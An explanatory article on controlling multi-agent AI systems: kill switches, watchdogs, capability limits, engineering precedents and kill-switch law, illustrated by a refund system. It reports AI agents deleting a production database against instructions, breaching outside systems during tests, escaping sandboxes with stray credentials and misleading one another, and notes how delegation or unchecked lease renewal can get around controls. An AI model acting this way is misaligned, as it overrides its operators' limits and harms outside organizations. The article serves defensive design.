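# Kill switches, watchdog agents and capability restrictions in multi-agent AI systems

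## The three controls and where they come from

Engineers build capability restrictions, watchdogs and kill switches into systems of AI agents so that people keep control of what the agents do. A capability restriction is a limit that the surrounding system enforces on what an agent can read, write, spend, start or override. A watchdog is a program or agent that observes other agents and can raise an alarm, block an action or trigger a stop. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning that halts an agent, a group of agents or the resources they need. All three ideas originated outside AI. Factories, railways, spacecraft and the shared computers of the 1970s all needed similar controls, and much of what their engineers learned applies to agents too.

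### Agents, and agents that start other agents

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces output such as text. The software around it, known as the harness, turns that output into a database query or a payment and feeds the result back to the model. An agent also needs credentials, the keys or passwords that a payment service or file store checks before it carries out a request. An agent without valid credentials can still write a payment order, but the payment service will reject it. Most of the controls that work reliably sit at such points, between the model's output and its effect.

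When agents can affect one another, an operator has to control their interactions as well as each agent's own loop. An orchestrator is an agent that hands out tasks, and a sub-agent is one that it starts or instructs. Sub-agents may start others, so the operator needs a delegation graph, a record of which agent started or instructed which others and with what permissions. Without it, an operator who stops the orchestrator may leave behind an orphaned agent, a sub-agent that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. Reid and colleagues also point out that an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as properly approved, so an agent that lacks a permission can get around the restriction by asking one that has it.

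Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Cutting off the chat would not have removed the file, so for control purposes a folder that two agents can both write to also counts as a link between them.

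In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found few that deliberately connected agents across business functions. The exception was programming, where commercial coding agents already start workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. Multi-agent systems can also harm organizations other than their operator, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026.

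### A refund system with 20 workers

A hypothetical shop uses AI agents to handle refunds. One orchestrator distributes customers' requests among 20 worker agents. A worker reads the request, looks up the order, checks a policy file that all the workers share and, if it approves the refund, instructs the payment service to send the money. Each worker issues 5 refunds a minute, at $40 on average, and the system runs for 1,000 minutes a day.

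| | One worker | All 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per minute | 5 | 100 |
| Money paid per minute | $200 | $4,000 |
| Refunds per day | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Money paid per day | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |

Almost all of this money should be paid, but the part that should not can be paid out quickly. If one worker goes wrong and pays every claim at the usual pace, whether or not the customer is owed anything, up to $200 a minute is at risk. If somebody corrupts the policy file, that rises to $4,000 a minute. Checking each refund by hand is impractical because, at one minute per refund, it would take 100 reviewers working without a break for the whole 1,000 minutes.

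### What each control can and cannot do

The money at risk in such a fault is roughly the rate at which it leaves, multiplied by the time until somebody or something notices plus the time the stop takes:

loss ≈ rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

With all the workers affected, eight minutes to notice and two to stop, the total is $4,000 a minute for 10 minutes, or $40,000. Restrictions limit the rate, a watchdog shortens the time to notice, and a kill switch shortens the time to stop. An operator with a slow watchdog therefore needs tighter restrictions.

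Capability restrictions work even when nobody has noticed a problem. They limit write access (permission to change data, code, money or settings, rather than just read them) and override power (authority to cancel or replace a decision made by another agent, a monitor or a person). However, they do not distinguish good actions from bad ones of the same form. If the payment service rejects any refund above $100, no worker can pay out $10,000 at once, but a faulty worker can still send wrong refunds of $40 all day.

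The watchdog has to tell the two apart, and it will make mistakes in both directions. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Some designs add a mirrored monitor, a second copy of an agent or monitor that receives the same input so that software can compare the two outputs. Copies help less than their number suggests if one fault can defeat several supposedly independent safeguards together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A watchdog that runs on the same model as the workers may well miss the same frauds that they miss. A watchdog that can only raise an alarm saves no money until somebody acts on it.

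A kill switch acts only after something triggers it, and it does not bring back money that has already gone. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from those that limit its consequences once it is underway. In their terms, capability restrictions belong mostly to prevention and kill switches mostly to recovery. A watchdog can do either, depending on whether it blocks a payment or reports it afterwards.

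### Four engineering ancestors

**The emergency stop.** The European Commission describes an emergency stop device as both the control that gives the stop command and the components needed to halt the machine's hazardous functions as quickly as possible without creating further risks. An edition of the international standard, ISO (1996), since replaced, required the stop to override every other function in all operating modes. It also required that no start command take effect until someone had reset the stop. A refund system breaks the second rule if its orchestrator replaces each stopped worker with a new one. ISO treated the emergency stop as a backup and did not allow it to replace other safeguards, since it depends on a person seeing the danger in time. Chemical plants and refineries address this with a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that closes the valve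 when pressure passes a set limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. The system is separate from the equipment that runs the process day to day so that a fault in the controller does not disable the protection against it.

A **watchdog timer** is a countdown that healthy software keeps resetting. If the countdown runs out, the timer restarts the machine or forces its outputs to a safe setting. Suppose the countdown lasts 30 seconds and the program resets it every 10. If the program makes its last reset at 20 seconds and freezes at 24, the countdown runs out at 50, 26 seconds after the freeze. With a countdown of T seconds and resets every r seconds, the timer catches a freeze between T − r and T seconds after it happens, or between 20 and 30 seconds in this example. A shorter countdown reacts sooner, but it also goes off when a program is merely slow.

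The Apollo guidance computer had a circuit of this kind, called the Night Watchman. *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (Copps, 1968) explains that the circuit forced a restart if programs did not check a register for new jobs often enough. The restart cleared the computer's outputs, including its commands to the engine and steering jets, and the software then rebuilt them from stored restart points. This suits passing faults, but where an error would probably recur after every restart, the designers had the computer abandon the program and prompt the astronaut to choose another. Similarly, restarting an agent that has a bad instruction in its memory or in a shared file is likely to reproduce the error.

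Apollo's engineers also faced an early form of the delegation problem. Their scheduler kept no record of where a running job had come from, so it could not end one group of jobs and keep the others. Instead, the software cleared all of them and restarted the ones that were still needed.

A watchdog timer detects when software fails to reset it on time. A worker that approves fraudulent refunds but resets its timer on schedule goes undetected. Engineers have partly addressed this, for example by letting the software reset the timer only after passing a set of self-tests, or by treating a reset that comes too early as a fault. The watchdogs proposed for AI agents go much further, since they have to judge what the agent is doing.

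**The dead man's switch.** A dead man's switch stops a machine when the operator lets go of it, whereas an emergency stop works only if someone presses it. Steam locomotives usually carried a fireman who could halt the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and trains often had a driver alone in the cab, so makers fitted a handle or pedal that applied the brakes when released. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a fatal heart attack, but his slumped body held the pedal down and the train crashed. Railways guard against this with vigilance devices, which make the driver release and press the pedal again at intervals to show that he is awake.

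The same principle applies to machines with nobody aboard. The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisory function must be unable to operate while that function is inactive. The software equivalent is the lease, a permission that expires after a short time unless something renews it. If each refund worker's payment credential lasts five minutes, a worker that the operator has lost track of can keep making payments for at most five minutes after renewals stop. A lease has the same weakness as the pedal, because a script that renews it without checking anything keeps the permission active, just as a slumped driver's weight can hold the pedal down.

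**Least privilege.** *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. Under least privilege, each program and user holds only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a permission. Another principle is to check every access for authority, including during recovery and shutdown, and to distrust shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check. If a worker proved its authority once in the morning and relied on that check to pay refunds all day, it would keep paying after the shop had revoked its permission.

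This last precedent is probably the closest to the case of agents because, unlike a frozen program or a jammed valve, an intruder may look for a way around the safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user, and reported that in penetration exercises on many different systems, users had always been able to obtain information they had no right to. They offered their principles as warnings for designers and did not promise that following them would produce a flawless system.

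### Fail-safe design, and systems with no safe "off"

Controls break too, and a fail-safe design is one in which a broken control does little or no harm. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so the brakes engage if a pipe splits. Electromagnets hold up the control rods in many nuclear reactors, so a power cut drops the rods into the core and shuts the reactor down. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to permissions by denying access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone entitled to enter, who complains. If the system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake lets in someone who should be kept out, and may go unnoticed.

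The refund system needs a similar rule for what the payment service does when the watchdog stops responding. The service can refuse payments until the watchdog returns, which engineers call failing closed, or keep making them unwatched, which is called failing open. Refusing is the cautious choice for refunds because the harm is mostly delay. In other systems, failing closed can be dangerous. For example, a door that locks when the power fails keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire.

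A system's safe state is the condition a stop is meant to leave it in, chosen so that halting does no further harm. For a lathe, this is usually standstill. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so its designers rely on duplicate engines and computers that can keep working after a failure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the later edition of the emergency-stop standard, excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Apollo's restart falls somewhere between stopping and carrying on. Copps says only that clearing the outputs put them in a known condition, and that the software then had to restore the correct ones as fast as it could because the engine might have been firing.

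Agents can be in the same position. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has tried agents that respond to a network outage by moving critical applications to healthy hardware. Halting such an agent halfway could leave an application offline. Similarly, if a worker is stopped after sending a refund but before marking the order as refunded, the next worker to open the order may pay it again. This is an old dilemma. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when an owner withdraws access to a file that someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption.

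### Controls that do not depend on the agent

A line in a worker agent's instructions can tell it never to refund more than $100, or a rule in the payment service can reject any larger refund. Both act as controls, but the instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even when a customer's message contains text written to persuade it not to, while the payment rule holds whatever the model produces. The computers that Saltzer and Schroeder described already enforced memory limits the way the payment rule does. Hardware compared each memory address a program used with the range allotted to it, and the program could not change that range.

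In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for agents. A gateway checks every tool call before it runs, each tool has only narrow permissions, and a separate supervisor enforces budgets and can halt the agent without its cooperation. Nowaczyk uses design reasoning and a worked example about a fleet of electric vehicles to show where the controls should go, but does not measure how often they would fail.

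Stops also differ in whether they need an agent's cooperation. Reid and colleagues recommend, among other methods, having the orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents. This depends on the orchestrator working properly, which is doubtful when someone wants to shut it down. They also recommend time limits on every agent's life and platform-wide caps on the number of sub-agents, neither of which requires the orchestrator to do anything. Cooperation is still useful because a worker that responds to a stop request can finish marking the order first. An operator can ask the worker to stop, wait a few seconds and then revoke its credentials.

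A control is outside the agent only if the agent's own credentials don't let it change the control. Suppose the $100 limit is stored in a settings file that the workers can edit, perhaps because somebody gave them write access to the whole folder. The payment service still enforces the limit, but any worker can raise it.

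## Deciding what must be stoppable, and who may stop it

An operator can stop only the agents it knows about, so the work starts with an inventory of every agent, what each one can reach, who else is involved, and the state each process should be left in when it stops. The operator can then decide who may order a stop and on what evidence. Governments are debating the same question, but most of their kill-switch rules were still proposals in early December 2026.

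### The inventory

The refund shop would list its orchestrator and 20 workers first. It should also list anything that uses a model without looking like an agent, such as an overnight job that tidies the shared policy file. That job issues no refunds, but a mistake it makes in the file reaches all 20 workers by morning.

The platform that starts the agents should also write the delegation graph, adding an entry each time it starts one. A list that staff update monthly will miss a worker that the orchestrator created an hour ago, and an agent that has gone wrong may not report its sub-agents accurately.

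How the shop assigns credentials determines how precisely it can stop workers. If all the workers share one payment key, revoking it halts all of them, even when only one is faulty. With a key for each worker, the shop can cut off the faulty one and delay 5 refunds a minute instead of 100. Over a half-hour stop, 150 customers would wait instead of 3,000. For each credential, the inventory should record who issued it, which agents hold it, what it permits and when it expires.

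The entry for each shared service should list what else uses it. If payroll runs through the same payment service as refunds, switching that service off to stop bad refunds also stops wages. The shop also needs entries for the outside companies it depends on (its model provider, cloud company and payment company). Each entry should list whom to call outside working hours and what the contract entitles the shop to ask for.

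Each process then needs its own safe state. For payments, this could mean that no new payments go out, every refund already sent appears in the order records, and unhandled requests stay in the queue. For customer messages, it could be an automatic reply that a person will follow up. Updates to the order records should stop last, so that workers can still record refunds already on their way.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a briefing for corporate risk officers, recommends documenting how staff can disable each high-impact system, who can do it, how long it takes and what breaks downstream. Some systems need to be stopped faster than others. An agent that sends money must be stoppable at any hour, while one that drafts replies for staff to send can be left running until the office opens.

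### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible kill switches at several levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the software and networks through which it acts. The "intervention owner" is whoever has technical control of a switch, and may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. Switches at every level can be narrow or blunt. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or shut down completely.

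The table applies this approach to the refund shop and treats credentials as a level of their own.

| Level | Who controls the switch | Narrow stop | Blunt stop | Who else a blunt stop affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Owner or host of the hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster | Everyone whose work runs on the cluster |
| Data center | Data center operator | Cut power to one rack | Cut power to the site | Every tenant, including those that do not use AI |
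| Network | Internet or cloud provider, or the shop's own network staff | Block one address | Disconnect a range of addresses | Other services at those addresses |
| Model access | Model provider | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model | Every customer of that model |
| Agent software | The shop, or the harness's supplier | End one worker's loop | Block the harness everywhere | Other users of the harness |
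| Credentials | The service that issues or checks them | Revoke one worker's payment key | Revoke every key to the payment service | Payroll and other users of the service |

A stop that affects only a small piece of hardware can still fail to stop the intended system. Model providers commonly process many customers' requests on the same chip and send them elsewhere when a chip fails. Disconnecting one chip would briefly interrupt other customers and leave the faulty refund worker running. A chip-level stop makes more sense against a system that has its hardware to itself, such as a training run or a stolen model on rented machines.

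Suspending model access may also fail to stop the workers, because many operators set up their harness to switch to a second provider when the first one fails. If the first provider suspends the shop's account because its workers are misbehaving, the harness may restart the same workers on another model, with the same credentials and the same corrupted policy file. After a suspension, unlike an outage, the harness should wait for a person before switching.

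For the shop, revoking credentials usually does the least damage. Payments stop, but workers can still read orders and draft replies. Revocation fails if a worker holds a key that is missing from the inventory. "Stopping agents and everything they have started" covers how to revoke keys quickly and make sure nothing survives, and "Cutting the links between agents" covers network cuts.

The right switch also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues describe two contrasting cases. A provider can block a malicious customer of a commercial model by address or account, but halting an agent that has escaped its test environment without the provider's knowledge may take several broad stops, coordinated among different owners. They suggest that before ordering any stop, somebody needs to know where the incident originates, which combination of switches would halt it with the least disruption,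 who owns those switches and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop worked. An operator can look up most of the owners and their phone numbers beforehand, but it can't know the origin until the incident happens, so it needs logs that trace an action back to an agent and an account.

### How an operator's reach shrinks

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance the interacting agents can rely on. In each tier further out, other parties hold more of the controls.

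Under **singular governance**, one organization governs every agent. The refund shop fits this description as long as its workers deal only with one another and with ordinary software. The shop can stop any worker, change its permissions or rewrite the rules overnight without asking anyone, but it does not own the model or the chips.

Under **federated governance**, several organizations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Suppose the shop joins a marketplace where suppliers' agents negotiate with its own over who pays for returned goods. The shop can still stop its own workers and refuse a supplier's requests. But if a supplier's agent sends false claims to every shop in the marketplace, only the supplier can halt that agent, and only the marketplace can suspend its membership. Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives create new failures at this tier. In this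 example, the supplier profits while its faulty agent keeps winning negotiations, so it has little reason to stop the agent quickly.

Before it joins, the shop should therefore get a written agreement on who may suspend a member's agents, what evidence they need, how quickly they must act, and what happens to half-finished transactions. If the agreement doesn't cover half-finished transactions, the shop may have shipped a replacement for goods whose return nobody can confirm after a stop.

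In an **open environment**, agents from anywhere interact over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them. Customers' personal agents might file refund claims through the shop's website. If thousands of them start using wording that gets bad claims approved, the shop can't stop them or even reliably count them, and a blocked agent can return under another name. The shop can restrict what it accepts, such as by taking claims only through a fixed form with an order number. As a last resort, it can close its refund desk, but that also shuts out honest customers.

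Reid and colleagues use the tiers to identify who is in a position to act on each risk, and for some risks no existing actor is. A designer therefore has reason to set tighter limits on the shop's own agents as the shop moves outward through the tiers, because the shop can still control those agents. A limit on how much they can pay out matters more when nobody can switch off the agents asking for the money.

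### Who decides, and what silence means

Even inside one organization, a stop can fail because nobody is sure they have the authority to order it. If an engineer sees all the refund workers paying every claim, at a combined $4,000 a minute, and waits 15 minutes for a manager's approval, the workers may pay out another $60,000.

How sure should the engineer be? Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, L the loss per minute if the fault is real, and C the cost per minute of stopping. A stop pays for itself when

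p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose each delayed refund costs the shop $1 in complaints and extra work. Stopping all the workers delays 100 refunds a minute, so C is $100. L is up to $4,000, which makes the threshold 2.5%, so the shop should stop the workers even if only one alarm in 40 is genuine. If stopping cost $3,000 a minute, as it might for agents that keep a phone network running, the threshold would be 75%. These estimates will be rough, but it is more useful to agree on them in advance than to argue during an incident.

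Since a wrongful stop does the shop so little harm, anyone on duty should be able to order one without permission. Restarting needs more care, so the shop could require a second person to confirm that the cause is gone, in line with the machinery rule that a start command must wait for a reset.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when the watchdog raises an alarm and no one answers. If the workers keep running and the on-call engineer sleeps through the alarm for an hour, the shop could lose up to $240,000. If the workers stop after two minutes without a reply, the shop could lose up to $8,000 during the wait, so refund workers should stop by default. Where a halt is itself dangerous, agents could instead switch to a restricted mode if no one answers, finishing work in progress and starting nothing new.

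Bureau of AI advises writing down which observable events move an incident from routine handling to senior staff and then to outside notification, and naming a decision-maker and deputy for each stage. Its examples include a model acting outside its test environment. "Suspicious behavior" would be a poor trigger because two people reading the same log could disagree about whether it had occurred.

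### What the law requires now

**European Union.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The high-risk category includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not a refund system. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the general start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator should check the Act's amended text for the date that applies to its system.

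California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. None of these provisions gives an official the power to order a shutdown.

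**US federal law.** Congress has not enacted a kill-switch law, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the episode. Cutting off access to a model is a blunt kind of stop. If the refund shop, which handles 100,000 refunds each working day, had depended on one of those models and had no backup, 19 days without it would have left about 1.9 million requests waiting.

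### What lawmakers have proposed

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would curtail innovation, according to CalMatters.

On September 18, 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue agents, Newsom revived the idea of a shutoff in an order to state agencies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*) but did not require one.

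The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) adds that the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

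The most detailed text in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23. It would apply to companies that give others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with slowing a system or disabling one capability, and includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

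The Secretary could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the AI of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
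- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the order would stand. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

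The bill excludes events that occur during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing. This exclusion might cover the very incident that lawmakers cited in support of the bill. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that they cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the article calls a testing scare. Because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, a lawyer could argue that an agent which breaks out of a test has left that environment, but the text does not settle the point.

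Other federal proposals are less developed or have stalled. Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. The Senate blocked the request in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for controlling agents. CSET's analysts also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, among kill-switch proposals.

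Two further draft federal bills differ on whether states could set their own AI rules. The bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws, possibly including any shutdown power that California creates. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. It would also allow emergency stops of models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

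Courts offer another route. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A court-ordered freeze would restrain new models but might not affect agents already running.

### Should governments be able to order a stop?

The main argument for giving governments the power to shut down a model is that the company that controls the switch may not want to use it. Shutting down a popular model costs its developer revenue immediately, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on people with no connection to the company. California's proposal addresses this by reserving the state's power for companies that refuse to act. A government may also be the only party able to make several companies act together when an escaped agent is using their machines and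 networks.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do little for that second problem. Its orders go to the covered company, usually the model's provider. The definition would exclude an internet company that carries the agent's traffic and a small firm running a downloaded copy of a model. The provider can stop an agent that calls its servers for every step, but if the agent runs from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on somebody else's machines, the order goes to a company that doesn't control those machines.

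Opponents point first to collateral damage. TechRepublic raised concerns about business continuity, and an official may order a model offline that a hospital or bank relies on for essential work. The House bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and requires orders to be proportionate. The triggers are a harder problem. Bureau of AI notes that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment, not measurement. The House bill's definitions are longer but also very broad, since an agent can pursue an unintended goal just by misreading an instruction, even if it harms nobody. Much would depend on whether officials used the graduated measures or went straight to a shutdown.

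Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The article cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development, so the pressure to use such a power could be considerable. Under the House bill, a company that believed a shutdown order was mistaken or political could wait up to a week for the issuing official to answer, with its system offline throughout.

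Requiring developers to be able to stop their systems is easier to defend than giving the government power to order a stop. A stop mechanism costs money to build and test, but it interrupts nobody until someone uses it, and a government order is worthless if the developer cannot carry it out. The power to order a stop is best suited to slow or continuing emergencies in which a company will not act. It would rarely help with a fault like the refund shop's, which can cost $240,000 in the hour it might take three federal officials to confer.

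## Limiting what agents may write, spend and override

A refund limit enforced by the payment service applies to the first wrong refund, before anyone has to decide whether to stop the agent. The designer must decide where to enforce each limit, how tight to make it, when to relax it, and which agents may overrule others.

### How a limit works outside the model

Suppose worker 7 decides to refund $40 on order 1182. Its model writes the request, and the harness passes it to a gateway of the kind Nowaczyk proposes. The gateway:

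1. identifies the sender as worker 7, and not just as "a refund worker";
2. checks that worker 7 may issue refunds at this moment and that nobody has already refunded the order;
3. compares the $40 with the $100 limit and with what remains in the budgets for that worker, order and customer;
4. reserves the $40, attaches a payment credential and sends the request to the payment service;
5. records the worker, the task, the amount and the result.

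The first step is to give every running copy of an agent its own identity. Reid and colleagues advise against letting agents work under shared credentials or under the login of the person they serve. When agents share a credential, no one can tell from the log which one acted, a problem that also arose with OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that handles refunds under a manager's login might also be able to open the payroll system.

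The third step needs several budgets because a worker can split a $1,000 refund into ten payments of $100. The fourth step reserves the money before paying it because a worker with $40 left might request two $40 refunds at once, and a gateway that only checks the balance may approve both.

In this design, the worker never sees the payment credential, so it can't leak it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar technique for confidential data: agents handle placeholders, and a trusted program substitutes the real values after checking permission. The gateway can also request a credential that covers only order 1182, allows at most $40 and expires within minutes, so it would be of little use to a thief.

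*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists narrow tool permissions and credentials among an agent's core components, along with a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. It matters because the gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. A worker that can run code and finds a payment key in a folder can call the payment service directly. The shop should therefore let workers connect only to the gateway, and have the payment service refuse requests that don't come from the gateway.

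### When the limit exists only in words

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it still had the access needed to delete the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so an agent that ignores the same instruction can destroy only test data. Reid and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of the dramatic failures that become public, while companies rarely report the subtler ones they find internally.

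Instructions can also describe a restriction that isn't in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth in that search. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have revealed the fault sooner.

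In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The runs were hacking exercises with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the rate is a poor guide to how a refund worker would behave. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

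*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. The bait includes files, credentials and simulated internet services. A task may sound urgent or encourage the model to search, but it never authorizes the model to leave the sandbox.

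Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Other published figures differ, probably because they count different things. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, including attempts that led to no use. Use without reasonable authorization was rarer, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models.

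Mythos 5.2 behaves much better than Mythos 5 on this test, but the newest models still reach outside often enough that a designer should assume an agent will sometimes find a key that somebody left accessible. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this, since the key may help it finish its task.

Instructions still help. Models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told them to stop and report when they lacked access. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check on each command before it ran. With all three measures, unauthorized use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. Anthropic cautions that these rates do not carry over directly to real use, and that such measures do not replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

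### Caps on money and on the number of agents

At the normal pace, each refund worker pays out $12,000 an hour. If somebody corrupts the policy file and all 20 workers approve every claim, they pay out $240,000 in an hour. A cap of $500 per worker per hour reduces that to $10,000.

The same cap would delay nearly all legitimate refunds. At $40 each, a worker would reach it after 12 refunds, in less than three minutes, and the other 288 refunds it handles that hour would have to wait. Across the shop, the cap would delay 5,760 refunds an hour. At the $1 per delay assumed earlier, that costs $5,760 an hour, or $96,000 a day. The cap saves up to $230,000 in an hour when everything has gone wrong, so it would be worth having only if more than about one hour in 40 were like that.

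Raising the cap to $15,000 would hold up few honest refunds, but it would not stop a worker from paying bad claims at the usual pace. It would be better to cap only the riskier refunds. Suppose the warehouse scans returned parcels and 96% of refunds match a scan. The payment service could pay the matched refunds as usual and apply the $500 cap to the rest, which average 12 refunds, or $480, per worker per hour.

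| Rule | Most that 20 workers can pay in an hour | Honest refunds held in a normal hour |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $240,000 at the normal pace | 0 |
| $500 per worker on all refunds | $10,000 | 5,760 |
| $500 per worker on refunds without a scan | $10,000 without a scan, plus those with one | About 27 to 48 |

Some refunds still wait under the third rule because claims arrive unevenly. The lower figure is for a cap that resets on the hour, which lets a faulty worker spend $500 just before ten o'clock and another $500 just after. The higher figure is for a cap on the previous 60 minutes, which prevents this. One person could review either number of refunds at a minute each. The third rule works only if the workers can't write to the warehouse records, since otherwise a faulty worker could create the scan it needs.

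A cap on each worker is also ineffective if agents can start more workers. With 200 workers, the same $500 cap allows $100,000 an hour. If each agent may start up to b others, and delegation may go d levels deep, the total can reach

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

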